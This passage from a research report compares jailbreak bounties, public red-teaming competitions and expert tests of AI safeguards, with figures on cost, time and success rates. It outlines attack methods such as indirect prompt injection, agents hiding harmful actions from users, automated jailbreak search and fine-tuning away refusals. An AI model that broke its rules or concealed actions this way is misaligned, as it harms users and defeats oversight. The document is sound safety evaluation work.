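Invited testers had spent more hours than this on the prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, but the two tests differed in their classifiers, questions and feedback. For most of the earlier test, participants could resubmit a report only once. The results therefore don't show whether the public found something the invited testers had missed or had an easier job.

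### Anthropic's later bounties

In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced another invitation-only bounty, offering up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of unreleased classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. After the bounty ended on 18 May, Anthropic moved the participants to a new one for Claude Opus 4, which it released that week. At the time, it said only that its bounty and other testing had revealed a "small number" of potentially effective jailbreaks, and that it had a remedy for each.

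*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), published in January 2026, reported the numbers in a comparison of four versions of the safeguards. It counted a finding as high-risk if one attack got passing answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, and as universal if the attack got passing answers to all eight.

| Safeguards | Model protected | Queries from testers | High-risk findings | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty |
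|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the question | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious chats to a stronger one | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| A detector that reads the model's activations and passes suspicious chats to a classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

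By their finders' estimates, the four universal jailbreaks in the first row took an average of 27 hours each, about half the time the public challenge's winners needed. Anthropic had warned that its deployed classifiers might be weaker than those in the challenge, because they were smaller and were meant to block fewer harmless requests. It also expected jailbreakers to learn. Either could explain the shorter time, as could the change of questions. The universal jailbreak in the second row took 100 hours.

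Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the newest version and found one high-risk attack, which took 30 hours. This version refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so unlike the prototype, it was usable. It received less than a third as many test queries as the oldest version. Anthropic had meanwhile replaced half the questions, raised the top prize to $35,000 and cut the rewards for less universal attacks, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

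In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues correct the zero in the third row. Experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Cunningham and colleagues don't say how many jailbreaks there were or who found them. So a bounty that ends without a universal jailbreak shows only that its participants didn't find one in the time they spent. This also applies to the bounty for Fable 5, which ended without one.

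Even the company running a bounty has trouble measuring how much effort participants put in. Cunningham and colleagues left out queries from participants whom the classifiers blocked 5% of the time or less, because some of them may have been using Claude for other things.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has announced four bounties for universal jailbreaks on biological topics, the first two of which also covered chemistry.

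| Announced | Model | Questions | Top prize | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 10 | $25,000 | None |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 | $25,000 | None |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 5 | $25,000, later $50,000 | None |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 and later models | Not stated | $50,000 | None |

The first covered ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get all ten questions answered, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered with several different prompts. OpenAI accepted applications from people with experience in AI testing, security or chemical and biological risk. A confidentiality agreement covered participants' prompts, the model's answers, their findings and all communications.

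OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept these prizes and terms but disqualified any jailbreak that triggered moderation, OpenAI's automatic checks, even if it got all ten answers. Testing began on 16 September, more than five weeks after GPT-5 was released, so it could only find flaws in a product already in use.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), the next bounty had five questions and no set prize for using several prompts. It covered GPT-5.5 only in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding application. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a permanent private programme with rolling applications, doubled the reward to $50,000 and added GPT-5.6. OpenAI stopped accepting work on GPT-5.5 after 27 July.

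OpenAI does not appear to have published results for any of these bounties, including how many people took part, how long they worked, how many reports they submitted or whether anyone won. The doubling of the prize doesn't show whether anyone won. OpenAI might have doubled it because nobody had won and it wanted more applicants, or because people had won and it thought their findings were worth more.

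OpenAI runs a bounty that anyone can enter, but it excluded jailbreaks when it launched in March 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). It accepts reports of problems such as prompt injection, where text planted by an attacker takes control of somebody else's AI agent, provided the attack works at least half the time. OpenAI refers people interested in jailbreaks to the private campaigns, so someone who wants to be paid for finding a biology jailbreak of ChatGPT will normally have to apply and sign the confidentiality agreement.

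OpenAI publishes more about some of its other testing. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of tests so far, often within hours. Four private red-teaming organisations had also tested the model for more than a month. OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch, but doesn't say how many there were or how serious they were. A count of jailbreaks based on the card would therefore include UK AISI's findings but not those of the private organisations.

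### What confidentiality does to the record

A jailbreak reported to a private bounty reaches the one company that can repair the model, but the public may never learn of it. The best argument for this arrangement is in Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report. Anthropic worried most about a universal jailbreak that anyone could find with a web search, because it would help people who lacked the skill to invent their own. A jailbreak known only to its finder and Anthropic is much less dangerous.

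Secrecy also gives the company time for repairs. Anthropic estimated that adjusting its classifiers to stop a new jailbreak would often take between one and ten days, and that a deeper flaw could take weeks or months to fix. It tested the quicker repair on about 16,000 prompts from its first bounty. It used a language model to write variations on the earlier half, then trained the classifiers on those variations. The success rate of the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Anthropic can make such repairs without anyone else seeing the prompts, because the reports are private.

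The objection comes from ordinary software security, where researchers commonly report a flaw privately and publish it once the company has had time to fix it. Anthropic notes in its account of Fable 5's safeguards that security experts have long thought responsible disclosure helps defenders more than attackers. Publication lets other people check that the fix works and look for the same flaw elsewhere. OpenAI's published terms include no date when participants may speak and no exception for warning another developer whose model has the same weakness.

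The software precedent applies only partly, because blocking one jailbreak often leaves similar ones working. OpenAI wrote that it had worked to reproduce and mitigate the jailbreaks UK AISI reported for GPT-5.6, but that the institute expected more testing to turn up similar ones. Publishing the exact prompts could therefore help attackers even after a repair, and publishing the model's answers might reveal dangerous information about weapons.

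These are good reasons to withhold prompts and answers, but they hardly apply to totals, since the number of participants, hours and successful reports would help an attacker very little. Anthropic published such figures three days after its public challenge ended, along with broad descriptions of the successful techniques, and named the winners five days later. OpenAI could do the same for its bounties without revealing how any jailbreak worked. The figures may even reflect well on OpenAI, since hundreds of hours of failed attempts by skilled people would be evidence that its safeguards are strong.

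Confidentiality also delays the figures that are published. In the summer of 2025, the public record of jailbreaks of Anthropic's classifiers consisted of one universal jailbreak from the February challenge and a vague reference to a small number of others. The January 2026 paper added five universal jailbreaks and 16 other high-risk findings. There are still no public findings to count from OpenAI's four bounties.

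Anyone can test an open-weight model without applying to its developer or signing an agreement, and can publish the results at once. An open model might therefore have a longer list of published jailbreaks only because more of those found in closed models are kept secret.

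## Attack competitions run by HackAPrompt, Gray Swan and DEF CON

Less is kept secret in public competitions than in bounties. The organisers put several models or tasks on one website, let almost anyone attack them, and announce the totals afterwards. Some of the models have been open-weight, so competitions are among the few settings where the same people have attacked open and closed models under the same rules.

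Competitions also reward smaller successes than bounties do, usually one model breaking one rule once. Entrants collect as many successes as they can, a leaderboard ranks them, and many people win small amounts. The top prizes in Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounties go to a single jailbreak that gets every question answered, so a group of skilled people can work for weeks without anyone winning. Competition organisers end up with thousands of successes, enough to compare models, and they often publish some of the prompts. Most of the successes are minor, though, so the total is a poor guide to how long a universal jailbreak would take to find.

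### HackAPrompt in 2023

*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto et al., 2023) describes HackAPrompt, an early attack competition that drew more than 2,800 people from over 50 countries. They wrote more than 600,000 prompts, competing for $37,500 in prizes. Each of the ten challenges gave a model an ordinary task, such as translating a sentence, and entrants had to make the model print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key instead. They could attack GPT-3, ChatGPT or Google's open-weight Flan-T5-XXL. Entrants solved nine of the challenges within the first few days, but nobody solved the tenth, which accepted only emojis.

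On the practice page, about 8% of the attempts on Flan-T5 worked, compared with 7% on each of the two closed models. These rates don't measure how readily the models gave dangerous help, because the phrase was harmless and developers had no reason to train a model to refuse it. Schulhoff and colleagues felt able to publish the prompts for anyone to use partly because the phrase was harmless.

They later reran a sample of the successful prompts. OpenAI had updated ChatGPT in the meantime, and many prompts that had worked against it now failed. Flan-T5 had not changed, and about 90% of its prompts still worked. The Flan-T5 prompts that failed all came from a challenge that generated a new secret key on each run.

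### The Gray Swan challenge of 2025

Gray Swan ran a much larger competition from 8 March to 6 April 2025. UK AISI was the main sponsor, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also contributed. Participants attacked AI agents, which are models that can act through tools such as an email account or a database. Gray Swan simulated the tools and gave each agent written rules to follow.

The 44 target behaviours were violations of those rules, and Gray Swan introduced them in four weekly waves. For one behaviour, entrants had to get a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. For another, they had to get a sales agent to sell insulin above the legal price. Entrants attacked some agents directly in the chat and others through indirect prompt injection, for example by hiding instructions in a log file or a CV. The 22 models appeared under the names of stars and constellations,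 so entrants did not know whose model they were attacking.

According to Gray Swan (2025), almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts, of which about 62,000 succeeded, or roughly one in 29. Of the participants, 161 shared $171,800, less than $3 per success. Gray Swan awarded prizes for more than the number of successes, setting aside $5,000 for first-time winners and $10,000 for people who found harmless requests that the models wrongly refused.

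The five leading entrants each had 924 distinct successes, and Gray Swan ranked them by speed. The tie suggests that they had no targets left to break.

Automated judges decided most cases. They were either programs that checked which tools an agent had used or panels of three language models that voted. Entrants could appeal, and UK AISI staff reviewed the final appeals. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, the later paper on the challenge, gives examples of entrants fooling the judges. In one, the entrant had to make an agent write in French against its rules, and got credit by having it repeat "week-end" 100 times. Such cases probably make the total of 62,000 somewhat too high, but the paper does not estimate how common they were.

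### Differences between the models

Gray Swan calculated each model's attack success rate by dividing successes by attempts. The table lists the most robust model, the most robust one from another company, and the four named open-weight models.

| Model | Weights | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning | Closed | 110,089 | 1,613 | 1.47% |
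| GPT-4o | Closed | 100,109 | 2,415 | 2.41% |
| Command R (Cohere) | Public | 103,121 | 3,833 | 3.72% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | Public | 57,382 | 3,380 | 5.89% |
| Pixtral Large (Mistral) | Public | 65,599 | 4,084 | 6.23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | Public | 76,228 | 4,951 | 6.49% |

Entrants needed about 68 attempts per successful attack on the most robust model and 15 on the least robust. The three models with the highest attack success rates all had public weights. Entrants reached every model through the same page and didn't know which was which, so examining the weights can't explain this result. The developers' safety training is a likelier cause, especially since robustness was only weakly linked to ability in the challenge. The ranking is incomplete because seven models stayed anonymous at their developers' request.

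*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) gives average success rates of 27.1% for indirect attacks and 5.7% for direct ones. Both are higher than the overall rate of one in 29, and the paper does not explain why.

### Time to the first success

According to the paper's summary, nearly all the agents broke their rules for most behaviours "within 10–100 queries". That range measures how quickly an attacker succeeds with a collection of working attacks that other people spent a month assembling, not the effort of finding a new attack. Gray Swan replayed 4,700 of the best successful attacks against 19 models. A single replayed attack produced a violation for 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and ten were enough for nearly all behaviours on most models.

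Gray Swan must have recorded when each success happened, because it gave prizes for speed and for being first to break a particular model on a particular behaviour. But the paper doesn't report these times, so the challenge can't be compared with tests that report the hours to a first jailbreak.

### How well attacks transferred

Many attacks worked on models other than the one they were written for. Attacks that worked on the more robust models transferred best, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. One attack, reused with only the harmful request changed, succeeded on 58% of behaviours on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on each of Llama 3.3 70B and Command R. The collected attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini, which were not in the competition.

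Gray Swan's next competition on agents measured transfer in more detail. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models over three weeks, for $40,000 in prizes. Every attack was an indirect prompt injection. To succeed, an attacker usually had to get the agent to do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the final message to the user. Entrants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, about 3% of the total, and broke every model at least once.

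Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both closed models. The four open-weight models, from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Meta, were generally weaker against attacks than the Claude and GPT models. Gray Swan had asked companies to turn off any separate filters, so the comparison leaves out a protection that customers of closed models often have.

Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, including the open-weight ones. Of the 276 that had beaten Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 VL, practically none worked on Opus 4.5 and about 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, though 25% to 64% worked on weaker models. Someone who practised only on Qwen3 VL would therefore have learned little about breaking the strongest closed models.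 People wrote these attacks by hand, and attacks that a computer builds from a model's internals may transfer differently.

### How many people did the finding

Entrants in the later competition succeeded at a roughly constant rate, even after thousands of attempts on a model, so three weeks did not exhaust the model's failures. The rate stayed constant partly because entrants could reuse attacks. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates, so an entrant who changed a few words of a working attack could have it counted again.

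The 50 most active of the 464 entrants accounted for about 88% of the activity. Dziemian and colleagues identified five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several tasks and models. The largest worked on 21 of the 41 tasks and on nine models. In each of the four groups that covered the most tasks, a single person wrote every attack. Most entrants contributed little, which is some evidence against the simplest version of the many-eyes argument. A large crowd may still help by bringing in the few people who are good at finding attacks.

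Competition organizers have also become more secretive. Schulhoff and colleagues published the HackAPrompt prompts, but Dziemian and colleagues released only 95 attacks, all against Qwen3 VL, and none of them worked on a closed model. They gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on the open-weight ones, and gave the full set to UK AISI and its American counterpart. So even the failures found in open-weight models went mostly to companies and governments.

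Gray Swan has since expanded the programme. The new version offered $300,000 in prizes, Kahn reported in October 2026 (*AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). By December, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed 19 competitions and 8.5 million conversations.

### The OLMo challenge at DEF CON

The competition that came closest to testing the many-eyes argument was held at DEF CON, a hacking convention in Las Vegas, in August 2024. Entrants attacked OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data and code as well as its weights. They knew which model they were attacking and could have downloaded it.

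The organisers had added WildGuard, a separate open model that screened prompts and answers for harmful content. Entrants had two days and could reach the combined system through a web page or through Inspect, a UK AISI program for running many tests automatically.

The organisers asked for flaws, meaning systematic ways in which the system fell short of its published description, rather than single failures. According to the winner's account, published by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the description claimed that OLMo would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. One toxic answer would not contradict that claim, so an entrant had to show that the model failed more often than stated.

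*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 people filed 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available. The organisers returned most reports at the first check, usually because they showed one example of a known problem. To keep people engaged, the organisers introduced a $50 prize for interesting single prompts alongside the $500 prize for systematic flaws. So many jailbreaks then arrived that the organisers stopped paying $50 for them by the end of the first day.

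The prize for best single report went to one containing 20 ordinary requests for legal help, many of them about laws that did not exist. OLMo readily described the imaginary laws. The report used no jailbreak, though the winner had earlier earned a bounty for one. The organisers changed the model's description to warn against relying on it for professional advice. The winner wrote that the finding showed the model to be unsuitable for a whole class of uses, but a count limited to jailbreaks would miss it.

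The organisers found another weakness while reading the reports. When WildGuard flagged a request, the system asked OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, rather than blocking the request, so OLMo could still answer. The weakness came from how the organisers connected the two models, so nobody could have discovered it by studying the weights of either one.

### Whether entrants used the weights

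The published accounts of these competitions describe no one using a model's weights to find an attack. At DEF CON, most of the accepted reports came through the web page. McGregor and colleagues list attacks that use a model's gradients among the methods the event's tools did not support. Entrants could have downloaded OLMo and run such an attack elsewhere, but they had only two days. They would also have had to show that the attack worked on the organisers' system, whose filter settings were undisclosed.

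The winner stopped developing new prompts at one point because the shared system responded so slowly. A private copy on the winner's own hardware could have removed that delay, so public weights can speed up a search without anyone looking inside the model.

The team that topped HackAPrompt's Flan-T5 leaderboard could have run the model itself, but it worked only with prompts and outputs. It built a testing page that copied how the organisers' page communicated with the model, and sent about 22,000 prompts, some from programs that automatically tried combinations of words. The team reached first place after a day's work on the model.

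The Gray Swan competitions largely prevented entrants from using model weights by hiding the models' names. An entrant could still have developed an attack on a downloaded model and tried it on all the anonymous ones, but neither paper reports anyone doing so. As far as the papers show, entrants found the failures in Llama, Qwen3 VL and the other open models through prompts alone, and could have found them the same way if the weights had been private.

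## Expert red teams that report time and cost

The organisers of public competitions have published how many attacks worked on each model, but not how long the first one took. Specialists at the UK AI Security Institute report how long they took to find a universal jailbreak, and those at FAR.AI report the dollar cost of their automated search.

### The institute's timed tests

The UK AI Security Institute, which the British government set up in 2023, had studied more than 30 AI systems by late 2025. Its red team poses as attackers, tries to get past the safeguards of leading companies' models, and works with the companies to fix what it finds. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the institute said it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. The jailbroken models' answers were about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no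 safeguards.

The institute compared two leading models released six months apart. On the earlier one, a tester needed 10 minutes to find and apply an attack that was already public. The later one required a new attack and more than seven hours of expert work. The attacks worked on 98% of the harmful biology requests for the earlier model and 89% for the later one. The institute estimates that the effort required increased about 40 times, and expects that a novice would have needed far longer than its own staff to develop the second attack.

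It doesn't name the models or say whether the same company made both. If different companies did, part of the increase could reflect differences between companies rather than progress over time. Each time also appears to come from a single search, and luck affects how long a search takes. If the testers had the same chance of success in every hour, a seven-hour search would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true average anywhere from about two hours to more than 270. The change in the kind of attack is firmer evidence of progress than the forty-fold figure, because anyone who had followed the public discussion could have broken the earlier model, while the later one required an unpublished attack.

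The testers also have unusual tools. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, describes them attacking a chatbot that had refused to explain how to make a lethal mixture. Their own algorithm sent it thousands of questions and prompts until it gave a list of materials and a recipe.

### Differences between companies, topics and kinds of access

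The institute also published three comparisons of how long its experts needed to find a strong universal jailbreak. The longer time in the first row comes from a talk in which Davies presented the same work.

| What differed | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| The company, for biology requests to two recent models | 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| The topic, for requests to the same model | 10 minutes (outside biology) | 5 hours (biology) |
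| The access | 20 minutes (open-weight) | 5 hours (well-defended closed) |

The institute attributes the gap between companies mostly to how much they spend on building and testing defences, and to which products they give the strongest ones. Such gaps remained a year later. By December 2026, Gray Swan had tested the safeguards of 54 models with jailbreaks seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. A single attempt had a 5.7% chance of breaking the chemical safeguards of Google's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance of breaking those of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out a day earlier.

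The gap between topics exists partly because companies aim some safeguards, such as extra monitoring models, at a single category of harm. Biological weapons are also easier to guard against than many other topics because fewer people have a harmless reason to ask about them, so a strict filter annoys fewer customers. Protection can also be uneven within a category, and the testers found models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

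Davies thinks these differences explain why outsiders find the state of jailbreaking so hard to follow. A company can accurately report that its new model resists requests about biological weapons, and within hours people can post toxic answers from the same model. The petrol bomb instructions that security firms got from GPT-5 on its first day fit this pattern, because they fell outside the categories OpenAI defends most heavily.

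The written summary of Davies's talk misleadingly calls open-weight models "15x easier to compromise than closed systems". Davies gave no such number in the talk and said only that there had been much less progress on safeguards where attackers could manipulate the weights directly. The number matches the institute's chart only if the 20 minutes for open-weight models is compared with the five hours for a well-defended closed model. The weaker company's closed model took 30 minutes, and outside biology even a well-defended one took 10 minutes. The institute writes that the open-weight times were similar to those for less well-defended companies or topics.

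The source doesn't name the open-weight models, give the topic of the requests, or say whether the testers used the weights. It calls the result a universal jailbreak, which suggests that they used prompts. But it partly attributes the short time to things that only someone with the weights could do, such as removing refusals through cheap modifications and turning off monitoring models. If the testers used only prompts, the 20 minutes measure how weak the models' own training was, and a hosted version without extra safeguards would have been jailbroken just as fast. If they altered the model, the finding depends on access to the weights and has no equivalent on a closed model. All three comparisons may also use the same closed model, since five hours appears in each. In that case, "closed" in the last row would mean one unusually well-protected product.

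### Effort matters more than capability

Davies recalls that when he entered the field, some people expected jailbreaks to fade as models became more intelligent, because a smarter model would recognize attempts to manipulate it. The institute tested this with data from the 2025 Gray Swan competition, comparing each model's score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with the average success rate of a selection of entrants' attacks on that model.

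GPQA scores were only weakly related to robustness, accounting for slightly less than 10% of its variation in a linear fit (R² = 0.097). Davies notes that more capable models tended to be a little more robust, but the gains were far smaller than the forty-fold increase in attack time. In some cases greater capability could help an attacker, who might converse with the model in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model can't read.

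The institute concludes that robustness depends mostly on the effort companies put into defences. The low R² alone doesn't establish this, because the chart doesn't measure effort. GPQA tests scientific knowledge, which may be a poor indicator of a model's ability to recognise manipulation. The competition also tested whether agents broke rules in simulated jobs, a different task from refusing to help with weapons.

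The comparison between topics is better evidence. The same model took 10 minutes to break on one set of requests and five hours on another. Its capability was the same in both cases, so the difference must have another explanation, such as targeted safeguards. Biology is probably also easier to defend because it has few harmless uses.

If the institute is right, a comparison between an open and a closed model partly reflects their developers' budgets and priorities. Red teamers might break an open-weight model quickly because its developer did little safety training, and in that case they would have broken it about as quickly through an API with no extra filters.

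### FAR.AI's test of four closed models

FAR.AI's leaderboard of July 2026 measures the cost of automating the search for jailbreaks. It covers four closed models, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. Timm and colleagues started with 67 techniques, a few of their own and the rest from papers, code repositories and online communities. They adapted these techniques instead of copying prompts word for word, because companies block prompts that circulate widely. The set includes 23 ways to frame a harmful request, 21 additions that could strengthen it, 17 ways to change its format and six follow-up messages, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways.

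The team tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by one experienced tester. It wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 for each of the five domains. Half were technical questions whose answers would be dangerous whoever asked, and half openly stated a harmful aim. Each combination first had to work on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of another 24. The team tested only the combinations that passed both stages on all 72 requests, where they had to meet a 75% threshold to count as universal.

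Timm and colleagues used open-weight models to build this test of closed ones. A jailbroken copy of DeepSeek V4-Pro wrote most of the requests and produced sample answers, which the researchers used to make the scoring guides. Three open-weight models rated the technical requests, because closed models often refused. Outside specialists then reviewed the technical requests, though they disagreed more about the ones on chemistry and explosives, where many procedures also have legitimate uses.

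Three automated judges scored each answer for compliance, relevance and harmful detail, and an answer had to pass all three. The team checked the judges against human labels on 600 answers. The judges wrongly passed 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, so the team's counts are probably too low. Nobody checked whether the answers were correct, only whether they were specific enough for an expert to assess.

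Random search produced 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither it nor the team's other search broke Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Two weeks earlier, the team had tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and failed to break either model.

Even the weaker models were harder to jailbreak in biology than in other domains. Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. The experienced tester had found ten biology jailbreaks of this kind for Grok 4.3 but found none for its successor, Grok 4.5, which was about as weak or weaker in the other four domains. This fits the institute's finding that companies defend biology most strongly.

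### What the dollar figures mean

Timm and colleagues calculate cost in two ways. For the headline figures, $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, they divided their spending on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This is the average cost per jailbreak for someone who finds many. An attacker needs only one, so they also modelled the cost to someone who drops unpromising candidates early and stops at the first success.

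That person would pay more. The modelled cost runs from $102 for chemistry to $206 for hacking on Grok 4.5, and from $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who gave every candidate the full test instead of dropping some early would pay roughly five to eleven times as much. When the team varied the cost model's other assumptions, the dollar amounts changed but the order of the four AI models did not.

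The choice of method can reverse a finding. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 as the cost of a hacking jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and calls hacking its weakest domain. But hacking has the highest modelled cost of the four domains in which Grok 4.5 broke. The modelled cost rises when the successful jailbreaks are variations on the same trick or only just reach the threshold, so either could explain the reversal. The announcement also overstates the main result by saying $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain. Timm and colleagues counted a jailbreak if it was universal in a single domain, and none was universal in biology.

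The team calculated the figure of at least $14,200 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol differently, because it had no successes to divide by. Finding nothing in 1,000 random tries is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about three in 1,000. The team assumed that upper limit and calculated what the search would then cost. The same $14,200 appears wherever random search found nothing, including for biology on Grok 4.5, so it can't show which of two unbroken models is stronger.

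### Whether experts find different weaknesses

The experienced tester's combinations were universal far more often than the random ones and were also more likely to work across three or more domains. The tester relied on a small set of effective techniques, while the random combinations included many techniques that had no effect or made an attack worse.

Timm and colleagues then asked whether the tester had found different weak points or had only exploited the same ones better. They paired each of the two models that broke with each of the five domains and ranked the ten pairs by average attack success rate, once for random search and once for the tester. The rank correlation between the two lists was 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. With ten pairs, this means that a pair's rank typically differed by about one place between the lists. The team concluded that expertise makes attacks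 more effective against weaknesses that random search already exposes.

The result is directly relevant to the many-eyes argument. If it held generally, a crowd of unskilled testers would find a model's weak areas about as well as a specialist, and adding more people would mostly confirm what the first few found. The specialist would still matter for turning a weak area into a reliable jailbreak.

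However, the design of the test made agreement likely. Both searches used the same 67 techniques and spread their attempts evenly over the same 23 framings, so the tester could not invent anything. Some of the correlation may also reflect that Grok 4.5 was weaker than Gemini 3.1 Pro under both searches. The correlation measures agreement about which domains are weak, which is coarser than whether two people would find the same jailbreak. It is also based on one tester and the two models that were easy to break, since there were no universal jailbreaks to compare for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

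### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 under both teams

The institute's experience with stronger models suggests the opposite. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card*, published on 23 April 2026, described the model's safeguards as the company's strongest to date. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acts as an agent over several steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

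The jailbreaks that the institute later found for GPT-5.6 worked for long tasks such as developing exploits, and did not appear to lower the model's scores on public hacking benchmarks. This comes from a summary of OpenAI's account by Penligent, a security company that sells hacking tools. FAR.AI, however, found no universal jailbreak for either GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

Timing explains part of the difference. The institute tested GPT-5.6 before release, and OpenAI blocked the specific attacks the institute reported, whereas FAR.AI tested the public versions. The institute says any model it receives may have different safeguards from the public version. The teams also tested different things. FAR.AI sent single messages with at most a scripted follow-up and didn't have the models act as agents.

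The larger reason is probably that FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that fixed techniques tend to stop improving against the most robust models, where adaptive methods do better but cost more per search. The UK AI Security Institute's adaptive method, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, requires only feedback on whether the system blocked each input. The institute believes this method was the first automated attack to beat Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

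The six hours spent on GPT-5.5 would normally cost far less in wages than FAR.AI's $14,200 lower bound, but few people have the institute's skills or tools. Expert and random search may be similar only on weakly defended models, where public techniques are enough. On the strongest closed models, people who could devise new techniques found the universal jailbreaks, and a larger crowd trying known techniques would probably have found none.

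Outsiders can't check whether the institute's six-hour jailbreak used a weakness that FAR.AI's 67 techniques had come close to or one they could never have reached, because both teams withhold details of their attacks. The institute keeps its methods for high-risk tests secret to prevent misuse. FAR.AI left some attacks out of its test and redacts details of those that worked, though governments, AI developers and established security researchers can request the full version.

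## The red-teaming of gpt-oss in August 2025

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss and offered $500,000 to people who found new flaws in the smaller one. This search was far less secretive than UK AISI's or FAR.AI's tests. Entrants had three weeks and a full copy of the model, and several published their methods, so their work is a good place to look for failures that nobody could have found with prompts alone.

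### What OpenAI released

The models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, write out their reasoning before they answer. The smaller one runs on most desktops and laptops with 16 GB of memory, according to Infosecurity Magazine, while the larger one needs 80 GB. OpenAI's licence lets anyone use and modify them.

OpenAI also published the chat format, including the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reasoning and its final answer. Users can read all of the reasoning, whereas OpenAI's closed reasoning models showed only summaries at the time. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company chose not to train the models to keep bad thoughts out of their reasoning, because models trained that way can learn to misbehave without their reasoning showing it.

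OpenAI filtered some dangerous material out of the training data, especially on biological weapons, and taught the models to reason about its safety policies before answering. In its own tests with known jailbreaks, both models did about as well as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. They did worse than o4-mini at respecting the instruction hierarchy, the rule that a developer's standing instructions outrank a user's. OpenAI warned that developers might therefore find it harder to stop jailbreaks by adding their own instructions.

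The model o4-mini is a useful comparison for gpt-oss because the same company made both and they resisted known jailbreaks about equally well, but outsiders never had o4-mini's weights.

### OpenAI's test of hostile fine-tuning

OpenAI expected determined attackers to retrain the models to undo their safety training. Before the release, it tried to find out how dangerous a retrained model could be.

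OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker with technical skill, good training software, specialist data and a large computing budget could bring gpt-oss-120b to "High" capability, a threshold in OpenAI's framework for managing severe risks. It first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. It then trained one version to browse the web and gave it expert data on biological risks, and trained another on hacking challenges.

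An internal advisory group concluded that neither version reached the threshold. The biology version was good at answering written questions about biological threats. But on open-ended questions about repairing faulty laboratory protocols, every model OpenAI tested scored below 42%, the median score of 19 scientists with PhDs. On 350 virology questions, every model scored above the human average of 40%. The hacking version did about as well as o3, a closed OpenAI model that was also below the threshold.

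OpenAI also argued that the release would add little to what attackers already had, because other open models such as Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 came close to the retrained gpt-oss-120b on most of the biology tests. OpenAI had not retrained those models, and on at least one test it used jailbreak prompts to get past their refusals and gave them no web access. The lack of retraining and web access probably lowered their scores, so the comparison may overstate how much gpt-oss added.

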